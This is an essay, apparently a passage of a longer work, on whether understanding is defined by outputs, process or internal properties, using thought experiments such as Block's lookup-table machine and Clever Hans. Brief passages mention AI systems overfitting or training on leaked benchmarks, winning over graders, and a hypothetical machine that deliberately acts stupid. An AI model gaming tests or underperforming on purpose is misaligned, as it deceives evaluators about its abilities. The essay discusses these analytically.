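# Defining Understanding and Empathy by Results, Process or Properties, and What Each Definition Says About AI

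## Three ways to define a word such as "understanding"

Two people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it understands. Suppose a program reads short stories and answers questions about them, and both people judge its answers correct and expect it to keep doing equally well. One says the program understands the stories because it answers as well as a good reader does. The other says it doesn't, because of how it arrives at its answers or because it lacks some internal property. More testing would not settle the disagreement, since they already predict the same results and differ over what the word "understand" requires.

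Disagreements of this kind are common in the debate on artificial intelligence (AI), and similar ones arise over whether a machine can have empathy. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that disputes about whether current systems understand often stem more from differing assumptions about what understanding takes than from the facts. Real disputes are seldom as clear-cut as the invented one, though. Nguyen cites two prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, who believes that today's language models understand language as humans do, and Yann LeCun, who has said that current AI systems are not as smart as a household cat and do not understand the world. Part of their disagreement is factual, because LeCun also holds that the systems plan and reason badly, a claim researchers can test. It is hard to tell how much they would still disagree if they agreed on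 the facts, since Hinton, as Nguyen notes, does not appear to define understanding explicitly. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, expressed a similar doubt in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023), saying it is not clear that researchers mean the same thing when they affirm or deny that language models understand.

### The definitions

The definitions fall into three groups. In each, X is the entity and T is what X does or does not understand.

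- Results definition: X understands T if and only if X gives the right kind of outputs about T over a stated range of situations.
- Process definition: X understands T if and only if the right kind of operation produces X's outputs about T.
- Properties definition: X understands T if and only if X has certain internal features that concern T, such as mental content or experience, whether or not they show in its outputs.

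The same forms serve for empathy, where the output might be a consoling reply and the internal feature might be a feeling of sorrow.

Because the results definition is stated with "if and only if", someone who thinks that correct outputs are necessary for understanding, but not sufficient, rejects it as it stands. Each definition also leaves something to fill in, so two people who hold the same one can still disagree. Krakauer's own examples show how much depends on the "stated range". If one person asks for the spoon and another passes it, the two have coordinated, and we say that the second person understood. In the other example, someone is taught calculus and uses it on a problem the teacher has not yet mentioned. A results definition can cover both examples, since both are things a person does, but the range of situations is far wider for calculus.

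X and T need specifying too. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, points out that a question like "Do language models understand language?" leaves both unclear. X might be a whole class of programs, one trained program, that program with access to the internet, or the program together with the person typing its instructions. T might be the meanings of words or only the syntax of English. Answering "yes" for one pairing of X and T does not settle the answer for the others.

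The line between process and properties needs some care. A process is what happens between an input and an output. A property is something the entity has even when it is idle. A pocket calculator lying in a drawer is running no process, but its circuit for multiplication is still there. (This does not mean that, on the process definition, a physicist stops understanding physics when she falls asleep. The sensible reading of both the results and the process definition concerns what X would do if somebody asked.)

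Process and properties usually go together, because what a thing does depends on what it contains, but either can occur without the other. A child who does a long division while a parent dictates every step goes through the right operation but may keep none of it. Conversely, Chen and colleagues describe a person whose brain encodes information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies the law. We might hesitate to say that this person understands it. Someone who holds the properties definition in its pure form must either accept that the person does or add that the feature must affect behaviour. That addition seems reasonable, but it brings the definition much closer to the process definition.

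### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence for it

Something constitutes understanding if having it is the same as understanding, whereas evidence of understanding only makes it more likely that someone understands. Most people treat a high score on the bar exam as evidence that a law student understands the law, because candidates who do well have usually learned the law and can apply it. If the score constituted legal understanding, a candidate who had stolen the answers would understand the law as well as anyone else with the same score.

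To find out whether someone treats a fact as part of the definition of understanding or only as evidence of it, we can ask what would change their mind. If they define understanding as producing correct outputs, nothing discovered inside a program can overturn a judgment based on its outputs, but if they treat outputs only as evidence, such a discovery can.

A researcher's method does not show which definition they hold. Someone who holds the results definition may still want to look inside a machine, because no test covers every situation and knowing the mechanism helps predict the untested cases. Someone who holds the properties definition may run benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) because inspection is difficult. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers usually go beyond the benchmark, inferring a general ability to reason from a score on some reasoning problems. So even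 under the results definition, where understanding is the whole pattern of outputs over the stated range, a benchmark score is a sample that provides evidence about that pattern.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who has consulted an AI model about a perplexing case and knows that the model scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. A model that relies heavily on shortcuts could get the same score, so the score does not show whether the model is trustworthy. The model's record on similar cases is not much help, because which cases count as similar depends on the causes of the disease, which the doctor is still trying to find. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that only something that persists across cases can support trust in a new one, so one has to look at the process that produces the outputs. This is a persuasive argument about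 evidence, but someone who defines understanding by results could accept every step of it, because it does not establish that understanding consists in that process.

### Two programs that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues have an example in which nobody disputes the facts. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each expected input with a ready-made output; here the outputs are distances that somebody measured. EQUATION computes the distance from a formula:

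d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On an imagined assessment LOOK-UP gives the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION can do worse on times that are in the table because its formula leaves out air friction, whereas the measurements include it.

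For a fall of 3 seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 9 = 44.1 metres. If LOOK-UP has an entry for 3 seconds, it returns the measured distance, which will be somewhat shorter and more accurate for an object slowed by the air. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP returns nothing if its table lists only whole seconds. A programmer could add entries for half seconds, and then for tenths, but gaps would always remain. The programmer could instead make LOOK-UP average the entries on either side, but then it would no longer be just a lookup table. The average of the frictionless figures for 2 and 3 seconds (19.6 and 44.1 metres) is also about 1.2 metres too far, at 31.85 metres, because distance grows with the square of the time.

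Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark prefers LOOK-UP, holding that performance at least partly constitutes understanding. Dr Decode holds that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about.

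On the results definition, the verdict depends on the stated range. If the range is the set of inputs on the assessment, LOOK-UP is ahead by seven percentage points. If it includes times that are not in the table, EQUATION can answer where LOOK-UP cannot. Chen and colleagues use this second range to show that someone who defines understanding by performance need not agree with Dr Benchmark. On that reading, understanding depends on generalisation, which means giving correct outputs for inputs that were not among the stored or training examples. This seems closer to what people mean by understanding, but the results definition itself gives no reason for choosing one range over another.

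Under the process definition, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding for every input, even the 3-second fall, where LOOK-UP's answer is more accurate. This is because EQUATION derives its answer from the relation between time and distance, whereas LOOK-UP retrieves a number. Someone who accepts the process definition could still deny that EQUATION's three multiplications are understanding, depending on what the right kind of operation is.

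EQUATION also ranks higher under the properties definition if the required property is a representation of how distance depends on time. EQUATION contains that representation even when nobody is using it, whereas LOOK-UP contains only a list of pairs. If the required property is experience, the example gives no reason to rank either program above the other.

The process and properties definitions agree in this case because EQUATION both contains the formula and uses it. They could disagree if someone copied the formula into LOOK-UP's memory but no step of the program ever used it. LOOK-UP's process would not change, so neither would the verdict under the process definition. The verdict under the properties definition would depend on whether an unused formula counts.

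### How the definitions relate to other schemes

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding a little differently. They describe two core accounts, "ability-based" and "model-based", and two requirements that one can add to either. The table shows how their scheme corresponds to the three definitions.

| Definition or requirement | Term in Chen and colleagues | What matters |
|---|---|---|
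| Results | Ability-based account | Performance, including performance on new cases |
| Process | Model-based account | Algorithms |
| Properties | Model-based account | Representations and other internal features |
| Causal history, as an addition | Etiology-based requirement | How the entity came by its abilities or representations |
| Experience, as an addition | Phenomenology-based requirement | What it feels like to be in a state |

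The model-based account therefore covers both process and properties. This is harmless for many purposes, but it fails to distinguish a formula in use from one that is only stored in memory.

Causal history means how an entity came to have its abilities or representations, including its contact with the things they concern. An example from the same review shows how history differs from internal features. An AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never met another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history alone, since the outputs, process and internal features are the same in both cases. In the falling-objects example, LOOK-UP's entries come from measurements of real objects,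 and this history might give it some understanding of how those objects fell, though hardly of gravity in general. The example does not specify EQUATION's history.

Experience is harder to classify. A properties definition can include it as a required feature. Chen and colleagues list it separately, though they allow that it might be a special case of their model-based account. They suspect that, even where experience matters, it is more likely a cause of understanding than a part of it. For example, perhaps nobody can build an internal model of love without having felt love. The model would then be the understanding, and the feeling would be how the person acquired it.

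Other authors divide the definitions slightly differently. Nguyen separates behaviourism, which matches the results definition, from representational and functionalist views, which cover both process and properties. Functionalism defines a mental state by its role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. The views in Nguyen's remaining group hold that representations get their meaning from connections to perception and action, which is close to requiring a particular causal history. The blog post *Experiences, mechanisms, behaviors and LLMs* (2024) splits the question "does it understand?" into behaviour, mechanism and experience, which leaves no obvious place for a representation that is neither in use nor experienced.

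Some published definitions combine these approaches. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes that an agent understands a property of a system when the agent contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect that model to the system, and the model supports reliable prediction. This definition requires both an internal model, which is a property of the agent, and reliable prediction, which is a result.

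### The Chinese Room and learned models

LOOK-UP and EQUATION give different outputs when somebody asks about 2.5 seconds. The best-known thought experiment in this area removes any such difference in outputs. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) had in mind programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third batch with further rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers to the questions", and the English rules "the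 program". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he reads in the ordinary way, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. The rules can be any formal program, not just a lookup table. Searle uses the scenario to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding.

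Anyone who reads the code of LOOK-UP or EQUATION can see how it gets its answers. This is much harder with a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. A neural network, the usual kind of learned model, has millions to trillions of these numbers. A language model is a learned model that, as Melanie Mitchell described it in Quanta Magazine (2021), takes in vast amounts of text and learns to predict words. Nobody wrote a table or a formula into it, so researchers have to find out whether it works more like LOOK-UP or more like EQUATION, and the answer may differ from one task to the next.

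## Understanding as the right outputs

Anyone who holds the results definition can test a learned model by asking it questions and marking the replies, without first finding out how it reaches its answers. The philosophers and mathematicians who first judged minds by what they do, before any machine was capable enough to test, had reasons other than this convenience.

### Turing, Ryle and Wittgenstein

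In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Answering the question would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and taking those from ordinary usage would mean holding an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. In the game, a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place. The new question is whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when the man played (reprinted in MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, 2015).

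Turing probably did not mean this as a definition. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, described the paper as more propaganda than philosophy, written to make people take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. Turing also accepted that a machine might think very differently from us and lose the game for that reason, so at most he was offering a sufficient condition for thinking. Chen and colleagues point out that one has to extend the test to get an account of understanding.

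The philosopher Gilbert Ryle went further in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). According to the American philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ryle used the example of brittleness. A glass's brittleness is just its tendency to break easily, not a hidden state that causes the breaking. On this view, known as dispositional behaviourism, saying that a woman understands French means saying what she would do with a French menu or film, not describing something behind that behaviour.

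Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a similar view by studying language. He identified the meaning of a word with its use, and later philosophers extended this to understanding. In Chen and colleagues' example, someone understands the word "bottle" when they can use it appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular mental representation, so the extended view is an alternative to the properties definition, not just a way of testing whether someone meets it.

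### Reasons to judge by outputs

*Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) argues that we attribute understanding to other people based on their behaviour because this lets us predict what they will do next while ignoring the biology. A teacher who thinks a pupil understands fractions expects her to be able to adjust a recipe for four to feed six, and doesn't need to know how her neurons work. People made such predictions for thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about brains.

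This defence of the definition is weaker than it looks. It shows that outputs are good evidence of understanding, but when we judge other people, we also assume that their minds work much like ours, and we can't assume that about a machine.

Perhaps a better argument is that the alternatives risk a kind of chauvinism. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held that if a Martian or a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we would have as much right to say it knew the language as we would for a human, however different its mechanism. Block rejects the results view but accepts much of this. He imagines that we trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, then discover that their minds work on quite different principles from ours. It would be absurd to conclude that they had never been intelligent.

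The results definition also gives people who disagree a way to test their claims. In *Understanding Understanding*, the computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) complain that critics of language models appeal to ideas such as "semantics" or a "world model" without defining them well enough for anyone to check. If one side asserts that understanding needs a world model and the other denies it, they have no way to settle the dispute. Leyton-Brown and Shoham side with the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our conception of a thing is our conception of its practical effects. On this view, if two systems would answer every question equally well, there is no further fact about which of them really understands.

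### Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition

Leyton-Brown and Shoham first specify a scope, their version of the stated range. A scope is a set of questions and the probability of drawing each one. A label like "arithmetic" is not specific enough, because we expect more of a Fields medallist than of a fifteen-year-old. The scope can be infinite if a rule generates the questions, and it should include natural rephrasings so that a system cannot pass by handling only one familiar wording.

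They then take the scope as given, but deciding the scope is a hard part of the job. *Verbal parity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, first considers a machine that responds to any written input as well as a human would. That standard would cover questions such as what is in Tom Cruise's pocket, which he can answer but most people cannot. The post revises the standard to doing better than 95% of English speakers at any task presented in English, but acknowledges that this is still too vague to measure.

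Once there is a scope, every possible answer to every question gets a score between 0 and 1. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call an answer that scores 0 ridiculous. A system understands the scope if and only if it meets two conditions:

- average score over the scope ≥ passing grade
- probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ ridiculousness limit

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest a passing average of about 0.7 and a limit below 0.001 on the probability of a ridiculous answer. The limit excludes systems that score well on average but sometimes fail badly. A pharmacist who gave perfect advice on nine doses out of ten and lethal advice on the tenth would average 0.9, but few of us would say that she understood dosage. They do not set the limit at zero, partly because people who understand a subject have occasional lapses, and partly because no finite test could show that a system never gives a ridiculous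 answer.

"I don't know" is always a permitted answer, but its score depends on the question. It scores close to 0 for "What is 1 + 1?" and very well for "Does P equal NP?", the open problem of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Leyton-Brown and Shoham distinguish understanding a question from understanding its subject, in reply to the possible objection that a person can understand a question perfectly and still not know the answer. They argue that a person who cannot answer any question about the Second World War does not understand the history of that period, however well they understand the sentences.

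Nobody can ask every question in a scope of any interest, so the tester draws questions at random and works out what the answers support. The simplest case is a test with no ridiculous answers at all. If the system's true rate of ridiculous answers is r, the chance that n independently drawn questions turn up none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

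For n = 299 this comes to 0.00997, or 0.997%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the probability of getting no ridiculous answer in 299 questions would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. So 299 questions with no ridiculous answer support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence, and 298 fall just short. The 95% confidence means that a tester who always uses this method will wrongly clear a system with a rate of 1% or more at most one time in twenty.

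Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider a 1% rate of ridiculous answers far too high. They set a limit of about 0.0005, which gives a system a 95% chance of completing a 100-question exam without a ridiculous answer. Showing that a system meets this limit takes about 5,800 answers with no ridiculous ones among them, and if the system gives three, even 10,000 questions are not enough. Estimating the average score is easier, and 1,000 questions are often enough. When the results fall between the thresholds, the tester must withhold judgment and ask more questions. Having people mark 10,000 answers at $10 each costs $100,000, and that cost recurs whenever someone retrains the system.

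Explanations can make testing more efficient. Suppose half of a scope is multiplication and half is literature, and the system states the procedure it uses to multiply. The tester can work out how well that procedure does and use every remaining question on literature, which halves the width of the bounds. This assumes that the system really used the procedure it stated and that it would use it every time. Both are assumptions about process. Someone who defines understanding by results can make them consistently, but they show that even a purely behavioural test can benefit from knowledge of what goes on inside the system.

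Random sampling can also miss rare cases that matter a great deal. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* gives the example of a trillion numbers whose average is 100,000. Nearly all of them are small, but a thousand are around 100 trillion. A random sample of 10,000 would have about one chance in 100,000 of including a large number, and without one its average would be far too low. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot include such extreme values, but only because a fatal answer and a silly one both count as 0. The definition can allow for this by giving important questions a higher probability of being in the test, but then somebody has to know in advance which questions are important.

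### Block's conversation machine

Block's objection would apply even if all of these practical problems went away. He starts by repairing Turing's test. Human judges are too easy to fool, as Joseph Weizenbaum found with ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Anyone who mentioned their father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. So Block removes the judge and supposes, generously, that someone has managed to define a "sensible" reply. Intelligence is then the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks whatever. (By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, and the argument carries over to understanding.)

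He then describes a machine that meets this standard. A very large, very well-funded team lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and keeps those in which the second party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They put the list on tape, and the machine uses it as a lookup table with whole conversations as its entries. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on for the hour.

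The machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would stop admiring his chess once we found out. Block adds that the same machine would be no more intelligent if a cosmic accident had assembled it, with no programmers to borrow from, because the problem is how little it does with what it stores.

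Someone committed to the results definition can accept that the machine understands. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's version seems to require this, since the machine never gives a ridiculous answer and they even allow a precise table as an explanation. Most people find this conclusion hard to accept, which raises the question of whether the definition can avoid it.

#### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

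Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, works out the size of a modest version, which handles conversations of only 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for each of the 100 positions, which gives

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10³²⁰ entries. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ were something a person might say, 10²⁰⁰ entries would remain. Block's estimate for an hour of talk was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He suggested restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, but a 100-word conversation like Choi's would still need about 10²⁹³ entries.

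Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. The results definition is a claim about what understanding is, and an imaginary case can refute such a claim. For example, we can refute the claim that a forgery is a painting that looks different from the original by imagining a perfect forgery, whether or not any forger is that good. This seems right, but a pragmatist can answer that a definition only has to sort the things we might actually meet, and that no one will meet this machine.

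If a table of the required size cannot exist, then we can infer from outputs alone that anything that converses well for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. But anyone who argues this way is using the outputs as evidence of a better process, which is how someone who holds the process definition already sees them.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is correct, the results definition correctly classifies the machine as unintelligent. But it is difficult to identify the behaviour that shows this lack of intelligence. One candidate is the machine's ignorance of any news that broke after the programmers finished the tape. Block had already pointed out that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know recent news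 either.

#### Building in generalisation or compactness

Another option is to change the definition so that Block's machine fails. Requiring generalisation was enough to separate LOOK-UP from EQUATION because LOOK-UP had gaps, but it would not exclude Block's machine, since everything anyone could type in the hour is already on the tape.

A machine that looks up its answers in a table would fail if the range of questions were unlimited. As Choi observes, there are infinitely many sums, so no finite rulebook can answer all of them from a table. But humans would fail too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. Block argues that saying people would carry on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored already relies on a theory of mental mechanisms, which the behaviourist wanted to avoid.

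At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a further amendment to Block. Under this amendment, sensible replies count only if the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the resources it needs. Each extra word multiplies the size of Choi's table by 10,000, which rules the table out. Block's two main replies are that the amendment gives up the argument, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system, and that it lets in other doubtful cases. He imagines a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, without an exponential explosion, and Block thinks it would mimic your philosophy without doing any. He admits that his argument for this is incomplete, and readers sympathetic to functionalism may well disagree about the case.

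Choi's paper turns the demand for compactness into a formula:

intelligence density = log₂(number of independent outputs) ÷ (length of the system's description in bits)

Roughly, outputs are independent if knowing one does not help predict another. In multiplication, a table of the 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits, so its density is 6.6 ÷ 700, or about 0.009. A table for two-digit numbers needs 10,000 entries and at least 70,000 bits, so its density falls to about 0.0002. Adding the rules for carrying to the single-digit table brings the description to about 800 bits, but lets the system multiply numbers of any length. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, and the density is about 6.6n ÷ 800. This is slightly lower than the table's density at one digit, but it reaches about 0.8 at 100 digits and keeps rising. The 100-word version of Block's machine has a density of about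 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

In Choi's terms, a system *knows* a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. This rules out the lookup table, whose description grows with its outputs. But it is no longer a results definition, because it also depends on the length of the system's description. Choi accepts that two systems with identical outputs over a finite domain can get different verdicts. A short program that adds numbers of any length knows addition, but a circuit that adds 64-digit binary numbers does not, because longer numbers would need more circuitry. Choi reserves the word "understanding" for building and changing such mechanisms, and leaves it to later work.

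Unless the reply to Block is right that the machine's behaviour distinguishes it from something that understands, it seems impossible to exclude the machine by its outputs alone. Otherwise, people who define understanding by results have to accept that the machine understands, settle for a rule that works in this universe, or add a condition about what is inside a system.

### Understanding that never shows

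Block's machine produces the right outputs without understanding, and there are also cases of the reverse. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of super-Spartans, who feel pain as we do but have no tendency to wince, cry out or complain. If such people are possible, pain cannot be a disposition to behave in certain ways. A completely paralysed patient is a real example, and one that applies directly to understanding, because the patient may follow every word the doctors say without being able to respond. Block adds the case of an intelligent machine that acts stupidly because it believes that acting intelligently is not in its interest.

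The usual reply is to talk about capacities instead of dispositions. The patient would answer if her muscles worked, and the machine would answer if it saw some advantage in doing so. Block thinks this reply works, and he builds it into the version of the definition he later attacks with the conversation machine. But "would answer if" now covers changes inside the entity, so the definition has to rule out some of those changes. Block's example is Jimmy Carter, who could bear children if surgeons gave him a womb but does not have the capacity to do so. A woman who has never studied Chinese would also answer questions in Chinese if we altered her brain enough. We want to say that repairing the patient's nerves reveals an understanding she already had, while altering the other woman's brain creates a new one. The difference is easy to see in these two cases, but it is not obvious how to state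 a rule for it without mentioning what was in each head beforehand.

Still, hidden understanding may threaten the results definition less than hidden pain threatens Ryle's view. Pain is largely a matter of how it feels, so we can imagine pain that never shows. It is harder to imagine someone who understands the causes of the First World War but could say nothing new about them when asked, even if willing and able to speak. *True understanding comes from passing exams*, a forum post, asks what such an understanding would consist of, and anyone who holds the properties definition needs to answer that question.

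Chen and colleagues note that poor performance on a test can hide an ability that would appear under other conditions, so one failed test is weaker evidence that the ability is missing than it may seem.

### Tests that people train for

Chen and colleagues quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They report that even the best AI models overfit to popular benchmarks and struggle when the test data change slightly. The same forum post on exams describes the problem with a human pupil, whom an AI has to prepare for an exam. If the exam has only a few questions, the AI can get the pupil to memorise a few meaningless answers.

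Leaked questions can invalidate the earlier calculation. Suppose a scope contains a million questions, and the 299 on the test have leaked. The developers train their system until it answers those 299 perfectly, but it still gives ridiculous answers to 20% of the others. A tester who doesn't know about the leak will conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate of ridiculous answers is below 1%. If the tester had drawn 299 fresh questions, the chance of seeing no ridiculous answers would have been 0.8²⁹⁹, or about one in 10²⁹.

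Someone who holds the results definition can reasonably reply that the leaked test was never a fair sample of the scope, so the tester misjudged the evidence and the system does not understand by that definition. Testers can avoid this mistake by continuing to draw new questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also let testers add to the list of ridiculous answers afterwards, so that developers cannot know in advance every answer their system must avoid.

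Testing a system on new questions does not help if its developers train it to please the person grading the answers. In Turing's game, a machine succeeds when the interrogator mistakes it for a human, so a machine that has learned only to fool interrogators fully meets the standard. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition avoids this problem only if scores depend on whether the answers are right. If scores depend on whether the answers satisfy the grader, a system can raise its score by winning the grader over, as ELIZA did with Weizenbaum's secretary.

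## Understanding as the right way of producing outputs

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When asked for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, the philosopher Alex Grzankowski (2024) recounts how investigators questioned Hans with and without a crowd, with blinkers on and off, and with questioners who did or did not know the answer. The questioner's knowledge made the difference, because Hans was responding to small cues that people gave without meaning to.

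On the process definition, Hans did not understand multiplication even when he tapped the right number, because nothing he did involved multiplying. Most people would agree. But Hans can also fail the results definition, if the stated range includes questioners who don't know the answer. Grzankowski accepts that observing more of Hans's behaviour is how the investigators discovered he wasn't multiplying.

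### Same outputs, different process

A stronger argument needs two systems whose outputs are equally good over the whole range. Block's lookup-table machine and an intelligent person meet this condition for an hour of typed conversation. If only the person understands, the results definition cannot explain why. The process definition can, because the person works out what to say and the machine only retrieves it.

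X can understand a subject without working out every answer. Most adults retrieve 7 × 8 = 56 from memory, much as LOOK-UP retrieves a distance, and we don't conclude that they don't understand multiplication. They could check the answer by adding eight sevens, and they would have to calculate to answer 67 × 48. So a sensible process definition should be based on the operations X would use across the whole range of questions, including those X can't answer from memory, rather than on how X reached one particular answer.

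Knowing the process also helps predict new cases. Someone who knows how Hans produced his answers can predict that he will fail when the questioner stands behind a screen, however many questions he has got right before. Someone who has read EQUATION's formula can predict that it will be badly wrong about a falling feather. As with Queloz and Beckmann's doctor, these examples show only that the process is good evidence.

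The argument for the process definition is reasonable, but it depends on what kind of word "understanding" is, as well as on the evidence. Biologists don't count whales as fish, even though whales live in the sea and swim with fins, because their lungs, milk and ancestry explain and predict far more about them than their shape does. If "understanding" is a word like "fish", it refers to whatever process explains why people who understand a subject do well on new questions about it. But it may be a word like "vegetable". Cooks call tomatoes vegetables, and they aren't wrong just because a tomato is botanically a fruit.

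### Functionalism

A process definition also has to say which operations are the right ones, preferably without just describing a human brain. Functionalism can do this by defining a mental state by its role in a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire for the state to end. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity might play that role. Under this definition, if something made of silicon played the same role in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too.

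Functionalism grew partly out of a problem with behaviourism. Suppose Gene believes it is going to rain. A behaviourist would like to say that Gene is therefore disposed to take an umbrella, but Gene may enjoy the rain and leave the umbrella at home. What a belief makes someone do depends on what else they believe and want, so functionalists define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states.

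Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents):

| Input | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to state 2 | Coke; go to state 1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in state 1 | Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

State 2 in the table is whatever state a nickel puts the machine in from state 1, and in which one more nickel is enough for a Coke. It could be a raised lever or a charged wire. Functionalists don't think the machine wants a nickel. But the simplest version of functionalism holds that a vastly larger table of the same form describes a person, and that each mental state is one of the states in it. On this view, understanding the sentence "the bridge is closed" would depend partly on how hearing it changes a person's other states, such as her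 plans for getting home.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision*, the British neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels of explanation for a device that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level concerns what the register computes and why. The register adds because the rules we expect a bill to follow are the rules of addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles of goods separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions pick out addition and exclude other operations, such as multiplying the prices together.

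The middle level is the choice of representation and algorithm. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and a method that suits one may work badly in another. A cash register might use decimal digits and add them column by column, starting from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm that the register carries out with wires and transistors. Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays perfect noughts and crosses by a standard algorithm.

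"The same process" therefore means something different at each level. A shopkeeper could compute the same sums as the child and the register by dropping a pebble into a bowl for every penny and counting the pebbles at the end. All three would be the same at the top level, so a process definition that stopped there would add little to the results definition. At the middle level, the child and the register share an algorithm that the shopkeeper doesn't use. At the hardware level, all three are different. Anyone who defines understanding by process has to choose a level, and the algorithm is the natural choice because it separates LOOK-UP from EQUATION regardless of the hardware.

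Even the number of levels is a choice. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had listed four, with an extra one between algorithm and hardware for committing the algorithm to particular mechanisms. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, use five to assess whether AI systems are conscious, running from behaviour to the interaction between an organism and its surroundings. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models can be conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They stress that this range is not an estimate and shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions. The range depends as much on how an assessor weights the levels as on how they read the evidence. Nobody has done the same calculation for understanding, but a process definition also requires choosing how to weight the levels.

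### Two definitions of an induction head

Researchers who study language models define the term "induction head" both by results and by process, and the two definitions conflict in practice. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Clever Hans" has already appeared in a text and "Clever" comes up again, the head makes "Hans" a more likely next token.

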